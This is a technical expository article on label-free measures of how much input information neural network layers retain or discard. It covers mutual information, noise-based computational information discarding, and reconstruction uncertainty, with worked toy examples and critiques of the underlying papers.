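# Label-free measures of how much input information neural networks encode and discard

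## What it means for a layer to keep or discard input information

Label-free measures of input information quantify how much of each part of an input a neural network still encodes at a given layer and how much it has discarded. They need no human annotation of concepts, such as outlines of wheels in photographs or collected examples of stripes. Researchers might want this because annotation is slow and because a method built on annotated concepts can find only the concepts on its list. Network Dissection, for example, compares hidden units with image regions that people have outlined and named.

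A small image classifier, for example, might tell cats from dogs in greyscale photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. Its input x is then 1,024 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Each pixel is an input unit, meaning one element of the input whose information a method measures. In other networks, the input unit is an image patch, a point or a word embedding (a list of numbers that represents a word). Suppose the first layer has 200 hidden units. Each unit multiplies every pixel by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the total. A second layer of 50 hidden units does the same with those 200 numbers, and a last layer turns the 50 into a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". The feature of a layer is the vector of its activations for an input, written f = h(x), where h is the network's computation up to and including that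 layer. The network is deterministic, so the same photograph always gives the same feature.

The network reduces 1,024 input numbers to two, so some information is lost along the way. *Quantification and Analysis of Layer-wise and Pixel-wise Information Discarding* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses two toy layers to show why it is hard to say what information is lost. The first, which we will call the ignoring layer, gives zero weight to a single white pixel in the middle of a white wall; suppose that it copies the other 1,023 pixels unchanged. The second, the sum layer, outputs only the sum of all the pixels.

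### Recovery, influence and need

Asking how much information a layer keeps can mean asking whether the input could be recovered from the feature alone. For the ignoring layer it could, because the missing pixel's neighbours are all white and white is the obvious guess. That guess relies on what walls usually look like, and it would be wrong if a fly were sitting on that pixel. For the sum layer, the input can be recovered only when the total is 0 (all black) or 1,024 (all white). A total of 600, for example, fits a vast number of photographs.

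An input unit influences a feature if changing the unit changes the feature, which is separate from whether the unit can be recovered. Changing the white pixel doesn't affect the output of the layer that ignores it, so that pixel is recoverable but has no influence. In the sum layer, brightening any pixel by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1, so every pixel has influence even though its value can't be recovered from the sum.

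A pixel can also influence a feature without being able to change the prediction. Suppose that the layers after the sum layer label a photograph "overexposed" when the total passes 900. In a photograph with a total of 700, every pixel influences the feature, but no single pixel can change the label, because one pixel moves the total by at most 1. *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2019) makes this distinction for language models. It measures how much of a word's information goes into computing a hidden state inside the network, whereas an attribution scores how much each input unit contributed to the output.

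In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) compare pairs of features to relate what can be recovered about the input to what a task needs. They treat rebuilding the input as the most detailed task, since every label that can be computed from the input is a coarser version of it. Two features with exactly the same information about the input therefore have the same information about every such label. But two features can serve one task equally well while lacking different irrelevant details. For example, one may lack the wallpaper and the other the lighting. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, make a related point about single layers. The layers of a good classifier carry much information about the class, but they can also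 carry much about the input.

### Entropy and mutual information

The standard vocabulary for such amounts comes from Claude Shannon's 1948 paper *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone sees it. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

Shannon proved that entropy is the only formula, up to the choice of unit, that meets three requirements: it varies continuously with the probabilities, it grows with the number of equally likely outcomes, and it gives the same total whether a choice is made all at once or in successive smaller choices. Logarithms to base 2 give bits and natural logarithms give nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits. A pixel that is black or white with equal probability has an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy falls to 0.47 bits if the pixel is white nine times out of ten, and to zero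 if it is always white. A pixel with 256 grey levels has a maximum entropy of log₂ 256 = 8 bits, when all the levels are equally likely.

Conditional entropy, H(X|F), is the uncertainty about the input X that remains, on average, once someone knows the feature F. Mutual information is the reduction:

I(X;F) = H(X) − H(X|F).

Guan and colleagues write the information that the layer discards as H(X|F). If the sum layer takes only two independent pixels, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, the input has an entropy of 2 bits. A sum of 0 or 2 identifies both pixels, but a sum of 1, which occurs half the time, leaves two equally likely inputs, or 1 bit of uncertainty. The conditional entropy is therefore ½ × 1 = 0.5 bits, and the mutual information is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits.

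Suppose the ignoring layer copies the left pixel of the pair and drops the right one. If the pixels are independent, it keeps 1 of the input's 2 bits. If they always match, as in pictures of a uniform wall, the input has only 1 bit of entropy and the layer keeps all of it. The same layer therefore discards 1 bit or none, depending on the images. Shannon called this kind of surplus redundancy and estimated that of ordinary English at roughly 50 percent, ignoring structure beyond about eight letters. One of his methods was to delete letters from a text and have someone restore them, much as the dropped pixel can be restored from its matching neighbor.

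Real pixel values and activations vary continuously, so the sum in the entropy formula becomes an integral over a probability density p. The result is called differential entropy, h = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx. Unlike entropy, it can be negative. A pixel value spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a differential entropy of 0 bits, and one spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 has −1 bit. Differential entropy also depends on the units of measurement. Storing the same pixels on a scale from 0 to 255 raises both figures by log₂ 255, or about 8 bits. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the value is log σ + ½ log(2πe), which is 2.05 bits at σ = 1 and −1.27 bits at σ = 0.1. A single value therefore means little on its own, but differences between values on the same scale are meaningful. For example, making the noise ten times wider always adds 3.32 bits.

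### Why the exact quantity says so little

Mutual information is an appealing measure of how much of the input can be recovered from a feature because it needs no assumption about how the feature encodes the input, but it is typically infinite for a deterministic network with continuous inputs.

The mutual information between the input and a deterministic layer's feature depends on how precisely the feature is recorded. If we divide the range of each number in the feature into bins of width Δ and record only which bin it falls in, the mutual information between the input and this rounded feature equals the rounded feature's entropy. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Differential entropy* gives this entropy as −n log Δ + h plus a term that vanishes as Δ shrinks, where n is the number of dimensions and h is the differential entropy of the original feature. The first term grows without limit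 as the bins get finer, so the mutual information does too.

For the toy layers, the limiting value has little to do with how much input information a layer keeps. If the 1,024 pixels are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the output of the sum layer carries about 5.3 bits at a bin width of 1, 15.2 bits at 0.001 and 25.2 bits at 0.000001. The ignoring layer carries about 10,200 bits at a bin width of 0.001. At any fixed precision, the gap between the two layers is large, as it should be. In the limit, both carry infinite information, as does a layer that copies the whole photograph.

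*Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018) derives the same result in one line. The input fully determines the feature, so the feature's differential entropy given the input is minus infinity, and subtracting that from a finite h(F) gives plus infinity. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) proves the result without differential entropy, by dividing the input and output spaces into ever finer matching cells and showing that the information grows with the number of cells.

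Amjad and Geiger prove that, under two conditions, the mutual information between the input and a layer's features is infinite for almost every choice of weights. The input distribution must have a continuous part with a well-behaved density. The activation function must either rise strictly and smoothly, as sigmoid and tanh do, or stretch and shrink distances only within fixed bounds, as leaky ReLU does (it scales negative values down without erasing them). With ordinary ReLU, which sets all negative values to zero, or a step function, the mutual information can be finite because the features may take only a limited set of values. Where the theorem applies, any finite estimate computed from data reflects the estimator and the dataset more than the network.

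Any real collection of photographs is finite, and on a finite dataset the mutual information has a different problem. If every input has its own feature, the feature identifies the input, and the mutual information equals the entropy of the dataset. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a small network and 2¹² = 4,096 equally likely inputs. The true value is ln 4,096 ≈ 8.3 nats, or 12 bits, for all but a vanishingly rare set of weights. The sum layer would get the same score on 4,096 photographs whose totals all differ, even though the total is a single brightness figure that identifies a photograph only if one has the dataset to look it up in.

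In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that in a decoder-only transformer, the usual language model architecture, different prompts almost surely produce different internal states at the last token (a token is a word or piece of a word). The proof assumes smooth activation functions, random initial weights and finitely many steps of ordinary gradient training. They also tested trained models with 100,000 prompts and found no identical states in about 5 billion pairwise comparisons. The exact mutual information between prompt and state therefore equals the entropy of the prompts at every layer. It does not measure how far apart the states are, which varies a great deal. In Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, the two closest states were 0.001 apart in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 in the last.

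Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that such models are lossless. This is correct if the question is whether an observer with perfect precision and unlimited time could recover the input. It doesn't settle how strongly the input influences the state or whether the model needs that information, since a word can shift the state by a thousandth and make no difference to anything the model does next.

### Tolerance, noise and limited decoders

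A useful measure therefore has to limit either how precisely someone can read the feature or how much effort they can put into reading it. It can do this by setting a tolerance, adding noise, or fixing a decoder of limited power.

A tolerance is a rule for how far a feature may move and still count as representing the same input. Ma and colleagues write it as ‖h(x′) − f‖² ≤ ε, where x′ is an altered input and ε a small constant. With ε = 0.01, the output of the sum layer may move by 0.1, so any one pixel may move by 0.1 if the others stay still, while in the ignoring layer the white pixel may take any value. The tolerance therefore gives different values to layers that were tied at infinity. Guan and colleagues need a similar rule because their conditional entropy is lowest when no other input leads to the same hidden state, which is true of every input in a network that never maps two inputs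 to one state. In practice, they estimate the entropy by finding how much Gaussian noise they can add to the words while the hidden state stays close to its original value. Computational information discarding (CID) extends the same idea to pixels.

Noise can also be added inside the network. Goldfeld and colleagues add independent Gaussian noise to every hidden unit, which makes the mutual information finite. It is then roughly the logarithm of the number of groups of inputs that can still be told apart despite the noise. On handwritten digits, a network without noise made 50 validation errors on average. It made 50 with noise of standard deviation 0.05, 51 with 0.1, 86 with 0.2, and about 2,200 with 0.5. Accuracy alone therefore can't decide between noise of 0.05 and 0.1, but the choice changes the measured information. If an activation varies like a Gaussian with standard deviation 1,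 noise of 0.1 lets through 3.3 bits and noise of 0.05 about one bit more.

Rounding activations into bins has the same weakness. Goldfeld and colleagues show that the estimate rises towards the uninformative 8.3 nats as the bins shrink. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) describes the opposite case, in which the bins are wider than the gaps between clusters of features, so most data points land in one bin and the estimate falls close to zero. Much of the dispute over whether networks compress their inputs during training depends on the choice of bin width.

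A different remedy is to limit the decoder and leave the feature unchanged. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) start with the example of an encrypted message. The message has high mutual information with the sender's plans, since unlimited computation would break the code, but an ordinary reader can learn almost nothing from it. They fix a family V of allowed predictors and define the conditional V-entropy of Y given X as the smallest average of −log(probability given to the true value of Y) that any predictor in V can achieve using X. Usable information is the V-entropy of Y without X minus the V-entropy of Y given X. If V contains every possible predictor, this equals ordinary mutual information.

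Processing a signal can never increase its ordinary mutual information with anything else, but it can increase its usable information. Decrypting a message does this, and a later layer can likewise have more usable information than an earlier one. The amount always depends on the family of decoders considered. Almudévar and Ortega point out that two features may appear different under a rigid decoder but identical under a more flexible one. Reconstruction uncertainty (RU), which scores how well a trained decoder rebuilds the input, also depends on its decoder.

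*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) shows how much the recovery of input text depends on the decoder. It compares ways of reconstructing ten-token texts from the same last-layer states of the same model, GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The baseline search recovered 66.9 percent of the texts exactly, and 97.5 percent with twice as many optimisation steps per token and five times as many candidate tokens to check. In a side-by-side comparison, an algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues, which tests real tokens at every step of the search, recovered all 100 texts and took 0.65 seconds per token, against 17.8 for the baseline.

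## Measuring how much noise each pixel tolerates

Computational information discarding (CID) scores each pixel by how much random noise it can carry while a layer's feature stays close to its original value. The less a pixel influences the feature, the more noise it can carry, and the more of its information CID counts as discarded. CID does not measure whether a decoder could recover the pixel. Ma, Zhang and colleagues introduced the measure as strict information discarding in *Quantifying Layerwise Information Discarding of Neural Networks* (2019) and revised it for the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022.

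### Computing the score

The procedure uses a trained network, one photograph x and one layer, whose feature for that photograph is f = h(x). The layer has discarded more detail if a larger number of altered inputs x′ keep the feature within the tolerance of f. With thousands of pixels, nobody can describe the set of all such inputs exactly, so Ma and colleagues approximate it with noisy copies of x.

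Each pixel i receives Gaussian noise with its own standard deviation σᵢ, independent of the noise on the other pixels. The entropy of the cloud is then a sum over pixels:

H = Σ Hᵢ, where Hᵢ = log σᵢ + ½ log(2πe).

Hᵢ is the CID of pixel i, and the sum is the layer's total CID for that photograph. The constant is about 1.42 nats.

The aim is to find the values of σᵢ that make the total as large as possible while the feature stays near f. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so a few noisy copies will always land far away. Ma and colleagues therefore begin by requiring only that the feature stay within the tolerance with a probability close to 1. In practice they use a simpler condition on the average squared movement of the feature:

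E‖h(x′) − f‖² ≈ β δ_f².

Here β is a small constant, the same for every layer, and δ_f² is a normaliser that adapts the tolerance to the layer:

δ_f² = lim E‖h(x′) − f‖² / ξ² as ξ → 0, where every pixel of x′ has noise of standard deviation ξ.

The normaliser measures how strongly the feature reacts to a tiny, equal amount of noise on all pixels, so the allowed movement β δ_f² is roughly what equal noise of standard deviation √β would cause. Ma and colleagues set β = 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, so √β is about 0.012, or about three grey levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. CID is the entropy of the noise after an optimiser reduces the noise on influential pixels and increases it on the others.

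The optimiser minimises the loss

Loss(σ) = (1/δ_f²) E‖h(x′) − f‖² − λ Σ Hᵢ.

The first term penalises movement of the feature and the second rewards noise. Ma and colleagues adjust the weight λ, by hand or automatically, until the movement matches β δ_f². To make the loss easy to differentiate, they write each noisy copy as x′ = x + σ∘δ, where δ is a vector of standard Gaussian random numbers and ∘ is element-wise multiplication. The distribution of δ does not depend on σ, so they can draw δ, run x′ through the network and compute how the loss changes with each σᵢ. Gradient descent then updates the σᵢ while the network's weights stay fixed.

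Ma and colleagues ran this for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. By their count, a map takes 100 runs of the network. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, takes 300, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input, takes 5,000. The comparison slightly favors CID, because integrated gradients and LIME explain the output with a single map while CID needs a new map for each layer, so ten layers would take 1,000 runs.

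The 2019 version defined the tolerance as 1.5 times the movement that a small fixed noise causes, with a noise parameter of 0.01. If 0.01 is the standard deviation, this matches the later setting wherever the layer is close to linear, since 1.5 × 0.01² = 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. But in the formula Ma and colleagues printed in 2019, 0.01 is the variance, which would allow 100 times as much squared movement.

In their conference slides, Ma and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network that uses 90 percent of the information in object pixels at an early layer, and 60 and 40 percent at two later ones. For background pixels, the figures are 85, 35 and 12 percent. CID does not produce such percentages, because differential entropy has no fixed maximum to divide by.

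### What CID measures in a linear layer

For a linear layer, the optimisation has an exact solution that shows what the score depends on. The derivation is our own, not Ma and colleagues'. The solution holds approximately for a nonlinear layer if the noise is small enough that the layer responds almost linearly. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) uses the same approximation inside language models, treating the change in the output as the Jacobian times the change in a hidden state. The Jacobian is the table of all partial derivatives. For a layer's feature, it has one row per hidden unit and one column per pixel. Let wᵢ be the column for pixel i. Its length ‖wᵢ‖, the pixel's gradient norm, is the distance the feature moves per unit change in the pixel.

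Because the noise on different pixels is independent and averages zero, the cross terms vanish and the expected squared movement is

E‖h(x′) − f‖² = Σ σᵢ²‖wᵢ‖².

Giving every pixel the same tiny noise shows that δ_f² = Σ‖wⱼ‖². This is the square of the Jacobian's Frobenius norm, which *Beyond Confidence* uses as an overall measure of sensitivity. The task is now to maximise Σ log σᵢ while keeping Σ σᵢ²‖wᵢ‖² equal to β Σ‖wⱼ‖². The method of Lagrange multipliers gives a simple condition: σᵢ²‖wᵢ‖² must be the same for every pixel, so each pixel causes an equal share of the movement. With n pixels,

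σᵢ² = β A / ‖wᵢ‖², where A = (1/n) Σ‖wⱼ‖²

is the mean squared gradient norm. Substituting this into the formula for Hᵢ gives

Hᵢ = ½ log(2πeβA) − log‖wᵢ‖.

Within a layer, then, CID ranks the pixels by their gradient norms, in reverse order. Halving a pixel's influence adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, to its score. The total is

H = (n/2) log(2πeβ) + (n/2) log(A/G),

where G is the geometric mean of the squared gradient norms. The first term is the same for every layer with the same input size. The second is zero when all pixels have equal influence and grows as their influence becomes more uneven, because an arithmetic mean is never smaller than a geometric mean.

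Suppose a layer has three input pixels with gradient norms 2, 1 and 0.5, and β = 0.01. The squared norms are 4, 1 and 0.25, so their mean is A = 1.75 and each pixel may cause a squared movement of βA = 0.0175.

| Pixel | Gradient norm | σᵢ | CID (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.066 | −1.30 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.132 | −0.60 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.265 | 0.09 |
| Total | | | −1.81 |

If all three norms were equal, each σᵢ would be 0.1 and the total would be −2.65 nats. The 0.84-nat difference comes entirely from the pixels' uneven influence. Multiplying all three norms by ten would change neither the σᵢ values nor the total.

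CID gives identical scores to two very different layers that have the norms in the table. One outputs 2x₁, x₂ and 0.5x₃ separately, so the pixels can be computed exactly. The other outputs only the sum 2x₁ + x₂ + 0.5x₃, which infinitely many combinations of pixels can produce. CID also scores a layer that copies a photograph the same as the sum layer, which keeps only the photograph's total brightness. In both, every pixel has a gradient norm of 1 and a CID of −2.98 nats at Ma and colleagues' setting of β. This is the lowest average score a linear layer can get, so by this measure the sum layer discards as little as any linear layer can.

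The ignoring layer, which drops one white pixel and copies the other 1,023, is at the opposite extreme. The dropped pixel has a gradient norm of zero, so its CID is infinite, as Ma and colleagues accept. This makes the layer's total infinite too. In practice, a run stops after 100 epochs at a finite value that depends on the starting point and the step size. Ignored pixels can therefore contribute an arbitrary amount to a layer's average.

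*Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) found that the norm of the Jacobian from input to output can help predict how well an image classifier performs on new images. The total CID of a linear layer does not depend on the corresponding norm for its feature, because the normaliser divides it out. A rise in CID from one layer to the next means that the pixels' influence has become less equal, not that the feature has become less sensitive to noise overall.

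### Where a nonlinear network can differ

CID can differ from gradient norms when the noise changes the network's response in ways that the gradient at x does not describe. Suppose that one hidden unit copies pixel 1 and another outputs zero until pixel 2 exceeds 0.5, after which its output rises with the pixel. If pixel 2 is 0.4, its gradient is zero and the linear formula gives it an infinite noise level, but larger noise would sometimes push it past 0.5. With β = 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, the best σ is about 0.056 for pixel 2 and 0.011 for pixel 1. The finite σ for pixel 2 correctly reflects that the layer would react if the pixel were slightly brighter.

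Such thresholds are common in networks with ReLU activations, so CID may be more informative than a gradient for pixels that look unimportant at exactly x. Checking how often this matters takes little compute. For a random vector of standard Gaussian numbers, one per hidden unit, a single backward pass computes the vector's product with every column of the Jacobian. The average square of these products over many draws approaches each pixel's squared gradient norm. With 100 draws, the typical error is about 14 percent, or 0.07 nats in the predicted CID. If the optimised scores match these predictions, the optimisation has added no information beyond the gradient.

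The size of the noise also matters more in a nonlinear network. In the linear case, doubling β adds 0.35 nats to every pixel in every layer, so all the comparisons stay the same. Ma and colleagues tried several values of β on a ResNet, an image network made of a series of blocks, and for each value CID rose steadily with the number of blocks. Their choice of β therefore did not create the trend, although this would be expected if the network's response were nearly linear.

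### Comparing layers

The main argument for CID is that it allows fair comparisons between layers, which Ma and colleagues argue the usual attribution methods do not. Shapley values divide the network's output score among the pixels according to what each adds to different combinations of the others. A network with larger outputs therefore gets larger values, and there is no separate version for each layer's feature. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also divides the output score among the pixels, by passing it backwards through the network. These criticisms are correct, but neither method was designed to measure what a layer keeps. Rescaling Shapley values to a common total would remove the differences in magnitude, but the values would still describe the output.

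Gradients are a closer alternative to CID, since one can compute the gradient of the network's loss with respect to any layer's feature. Ma and colleagues tested them on VGG-16, a convolutional image network that they had trained to classify birds. In pairs of neighbouring layers, they divided the first layer's weights and biases by 4 and multiplied the second layer's weights by 4. This makes the first layer's activations four times smaller and the gradient with respect to that layer's feature four times larger, but the network still computes the same function. They report that the magnitudes of the gradient-based maps changed while CID did not.

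The 2019 version of this test leaves the second layer's bias unchanged, while the 2022 version also multiplies it by 4. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) gives the general rule for such rescalings, and by that rule the 2019 version is right. Suppose a hidden unit outputs 2, and the next layer multiplies it by 1 and adds a bias of 1, for a result of 3. After the rescaling, the hidden unit outputs 0.5 and the next layer still gets 4 × 0.5 + 1 = 3. If the bias is also multiplied by 4, the result changes to 6.

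With the correct recipe, CID has to pass, because dividing the feature by 4 divides both the squared movement and δ_f² by 16, leaving the loss unchanged for every σ. Passing confirms that the normaliser works, but it is not evidence for using entropy, since the gradient norm of each pixel divided by the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian would pass for the same reason.

CID needs its normaliser because, under a fixed limit on squared movement, making a feature four times smaller would let every pixel carry four times as much noise, which adds 1.39 nats to each score. Ma and colleagues make a similar objection to the word-level measure of Guan and colleagues, which does not fix the range of features and so may use a different range for each layer. *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2020) states the pixel version with only a fixed limit,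 yet lists entropy-based scores as the only kind that compares fairly across layers and networks. *Quantifying the Knowledge in a DNN to Explain Knowledge Distillation for Classification* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) includes a normaliser but leaves out the division by the squared noise, so its formula, read literally, equals zero. The conference version of CID has the usable definition.

It is less clear why Grad-CAM, one of the gradient-based methods in the 2019 comparison, should fail the test. Grad-CAM weights each channel's activations by the average gradient for that channel. The rescaling divides the activations by 4 and multiplies the gradients by 4, so in theory their product should stay the same. The test is a fair objection to raw gradients with respect to a feature, but not to every gradient-based method.

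### Rescaling single hidden units

CID is sensitive to changes that affect some hidden units more than others. In an appendix, Ma and colleagues consider halving the weights of half the filters in a trained network (filters are the sets of weights that produce a convolutional layer's channels). They acknowledge that this discards no input information in theory, because doubling the affected activations would restore the original feature. But it changes CID, because pixels that act mainly through the weakened filters now move the feature less. They mention invertible networks, which lose no information by design, as another case where CID fails.

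Their defence is that CID instead measures whether a pixel makes a large numerical contribution to the feature or the output. This works for the output if the rest of the network stays the same, because the weakened filters then contribute less to it. But the next layer can compensate. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) defines the operation for a single hidden unit in a ReLU network as multiplying its incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. This leaves the network's function exactly the same, so every pixel's contribution to the output is also unchanged.

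CID can change even when the network's outputs do not. Suppose a layer has two input pixels and two hidden units, each copying one pixel, so both pixels have the same CID. Halving the first hidden unit's value and doubling its outgoing weights leaves the network's output the same for every photograph. But the first pixel's CID rises by 0.46 nats, the second's falls by 0.24 and the total rises by 0.22, so the first pixel now appears to have lost more information than the second. Shrinking the first unit's value further, with its outgoing weights increased to compensate, raises the total without limit.

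The squared distance between features causes this, because it gives more weight to hidden units with larger activations. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves a similar result for pruning, where researchers choose which hidden units to remove. Rescaling individual hidden units can arbitrarily change their ranking by activation variance, but it doesn't affect the expected squared change in the logits, the network's raw output scores.

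Measuring movement at the logits would therefore make CID unaffected by this rescaling, but it would also give every layer the same CID, because a noisy photograph moves the logits by the same amount whichever layer one is studying. Dividing each hidden unit's movement by that unit's sensitivity to noise would also remove the arbitrary scale, but a unit with almost no effect on later layers would then count as much as an important one.

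Networks with the same architecture and training procedure may have hidden units with similar enough scales for CID to be useful. There is less reason to expect this between different architectures. Ma and colleagues also restrict comparisons of total CID to networks trained on the same dataset with the same input size, since the total is a sum over pixels.

### Independent noise

The assumption that each pixel's noise is independent explains why the sum layer and a perfect copy get the same score. In the sum layer, brightening one pixel and darkening another by the same amount leaves the feature unchanged, so noise that moved the two pixels equally in opposite directions could be arbitrarily large. CID does not allow such noise, so it does not measure this tolerance. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that real pixels depend on each other, but they argue that the noise can still be chosen to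 be independent, which they do to make the computation easier.

In the linear case we can work out the cost of this choice. If the noise could have any pattern of correlations, the maximum entropy would rise by

½ log(Π‖wᵢ‖² / det(JᵀJ)),

where J is the Jacobian. This extra term is zero if the columns of the Jacobian are at right angles, as they are when a layer copies its input. It is infinite for any linear layer with fewer hidden units than pixels. For example, suppose that a layer outputs x₁ + x₂ and 0.1(x₁ − x₂). One can recover both pixels from these two numbers, but the difference between them is much weaker than the sum. Independent noise gives this layer the same score as a copy, while correlated noise would add 1.62 nats. Allowing correlations would thus distinguish the layers that CID cannot, but most totals would become infinite and there would be no simple score for each pixel.

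Pixels in real images also tend to change together, for example when an object moves slightly. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) analyses simple convolutional networks on a task in which the exact position of the bright pixels varies. Pooling, which combines the activations of neighbouring positions, made successive layers less sensitive to small deformations and more sensitive to Gaussian noise. Such a network discards precise positions, but a measure that uses only independent noise can miss this loss.

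Cheng et al. and Zhang et al. both divide the image into a 16-by-16 grid and give all the pixels in a cell the same σ, which makes the computation faster and more stable. The noise is still drawn independently for each pixel. In the linear case, a cell's score depends on the average squared gradient norm of its pixels, so one very influential pixel can give the whole cell a low CID.

Noise has one advantage over earlier methods that delete as many pixels as possible while keeping the feature unchanged. Those methods need a replacement value for the deleted pixels, and Ma and colleagues point out that a value meant to be meaningless, such as grey, may carry meaning for the network. CID instead keeps each noisy copy centred on the real photograph. But a large σ at some pixels can make the copies look unlike any real image. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* found that a network's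 local sensitivity varies drastically with distance from the training data, so the scores for those pixels may partly reflect the network's behaviour on images it would never be given.

### A fixed tolerance

Zhang and colleagues justify the tolerance by its effect on the prediction. If the output changes by at most κ times the distance the feature moves, features close to f give similar outputs and can reasonably count as the same object. Zhang and colleagues limit the squared distance to τ and conclude that the output changes by at most κτ. The correct bound is κ√τ, because τ limits the square. With τ = 0.01, the output can change by up to 0.1κ, ten times their bound.

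A larger problem is that κ differs between layers and photographs, while β stays the same. Suppose again that the layers after the sum layer label a photograph "overexposed" when its total brightness passes 900. At β = 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, the noise moves the total of a 1,024-pixel photograph by about 0.39. If the total is 700, the label doesn't change. If the total is 899.9, about 40 percent of the noisy copies cross the threshold. CID gives both photographs the same score, even though many of the inputs that supposedly represent the same object as the second photograph receive a different label.

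Replacing the original probability condition with an average also changes what the tolerance means. In the sum layer, the squared movement varies widely between noisy copies, and 95 percent of them stay within 3.84 times the average. In a layer that copies all 1,024 pixels, the variations largely cancel out, and 95 percent stay within 1.07 times the average. If both layers had to keep 95 percent of the copies within the same limit, the sum layer could carry less noise than the copying layer, and its CID would be 0.64 nats lower per pixel. The original definition would therefore make the sum layer appear to discard less than the copying layer, even though the sum layer reduces a photograph to one number.

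## Measuring how well the input can be rebuilt from a layer

Reconstruction uncertainty (RU) scores each pixel by how much a trained decoder's reconstruction of it differs from the original. A low score means the decoder can rebuild the pixel from the layer's feature, whether or not the layer used that pixel. Ma and colleagues proposed RU alongside CID to account for the redundancy in photographs.

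### Computing the score

The decoder g is a second network that turns a layer's features back into images. Ma and colleagues train it on squared error and leave the network under study unchanged. They then add independent Gaussian noise to the pixels of one photograph x, as they do for CID. Each noisy copy x′ produces a feature, from which the decoder produces an image x̂′ = g(h(x′)). The RU of pixel i is

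RUᵢ = ½ log E[(μᵢ − x̂′ᵢ)²] + ½ log(2πe),

where μ is a reference image and the average runs over the noisy copies. An optimiser sets the noise levels to make the total RU as large as possible while the feature stays within the same tolerance as for CID. If a pixel's reconstruction is typically off by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, its RU is −0.88 nats.

Ma and colleagues describe RU as the entropy of the reconstructed image, but they set μ to the original photograph instead of the average reconstruction, which would be the natural choice because entropy reflects spread around the average. Their choice avoids a problem with decoders that produce the same grey square for every feature. Measured around the average, such a decoder would show no spread and score minus infinity, which means perfect certainty. If every pixel of the grey square is 0.5, a pixel that is white in the photograph instead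 gets an RU of 0.73 nats, which correctly marks it as badly reconstructed.

With this reference, the squared deviation has two parts:

E[(xᵢ − x̂′ᵢ)²] = (xᵢ − mᵢ)² + vᵢ,

where mᵢ is the average reconstruction of the pixel and vᵢ is its variance across the noisy copies. The first part is the decoder's systematic error on that photograph, and only the second reflects entropy. At Ma and colleagues' setting, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.012. If the decoder passes this noise on unchanged and also has a systematic error of 0.1, the noise raises RU by less than 0.01 nats. RU is then practically the logarithm of an ordinary reconstruction error, and the noise and the optimiser add very little.

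### The toy layers under both scores

CID and RU disagree about both toy layers, in opposite directions. The ignoring layer copies all but one of a photograph's 1,024 pixels, and the sum layer outputs only the total of all 1,024. Suppose the ignoring layer's decoder copies the 1,023 pixels back and fills the gap with the average of the eight neighbouring pixels. If the pixels are independent, the sum layer's decoder minimises squared error by giving every pixel the photograph's average brightness, which is 0.586 for a total of 600.

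| Layer and pixel | CID (nats) | RU (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring layer, a copied pixel | −2.98 | −2.98 |
| Ignoring layer, the dropped pixel, white wall | infinite | about −4.0 |
| Ignoring layer, the dropped pixel, black fly on a white wall | infinite | 1.42 |
| Sum layer, a white pixel, total of 600 | −2.98 | 0.54 |
| Sum layer, a black pixel, total of 600 | −2.98 | 0.88 |

On the white wall, the dropped pixel counts as completely discarded under CID but as recovered under RU. In the sum layer, every pixel has the same CID as in a perfect copy, but its RU is more than 3 nats higher. The two measures match only for the fly, which doesn't affect the layer and which the decoder can't reconstruct.

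The dropped white pixel even gets a lower RU than the pixels the layer copies. A copied pixel's RU comes entirely from the added noise, and averaging eight neighbours cancels some of that noise.

RU can also be low by coincidence. If the photograph with a total of 600 shows an evenly grey wall, the sum layer's decoder gets every pixel right and RU falls to −6.45 nats, far below the score of a layer that copies everything. Averaging over many photographs doesn't remove the problem. For random photographs whose pixels are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the sum layer's average RU is about −0.27 nats. The differential entropy of such a pixel is 0 before the feature is known, so a negative average RU would mean that a single number had removed some uncertainty about every pixel. This happens because RU takes the logarithm for each photograph before averaging, which gives lucky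 guesses too much weight. Averaging the squared errors before taking the logarithm gives 0.18 nats, and a score calculated this way can never fall below the pixel's true conditional entropy.

### The choice of decoder

Ma and colleagues use a decoder with six residual blocks, each of which adds its output to its input. They acknowledge that the decoder's architecture affects RU, but argue that scores remain comparable if the architecture stays the same. However, their decoder varies slightly between layers because deeper layers have smaller feature maps. Two to four of its blocks include enlarging steps, depending on the size of the maps. A difference in RU between an early and a late layer may therefore come partly from the decoder.

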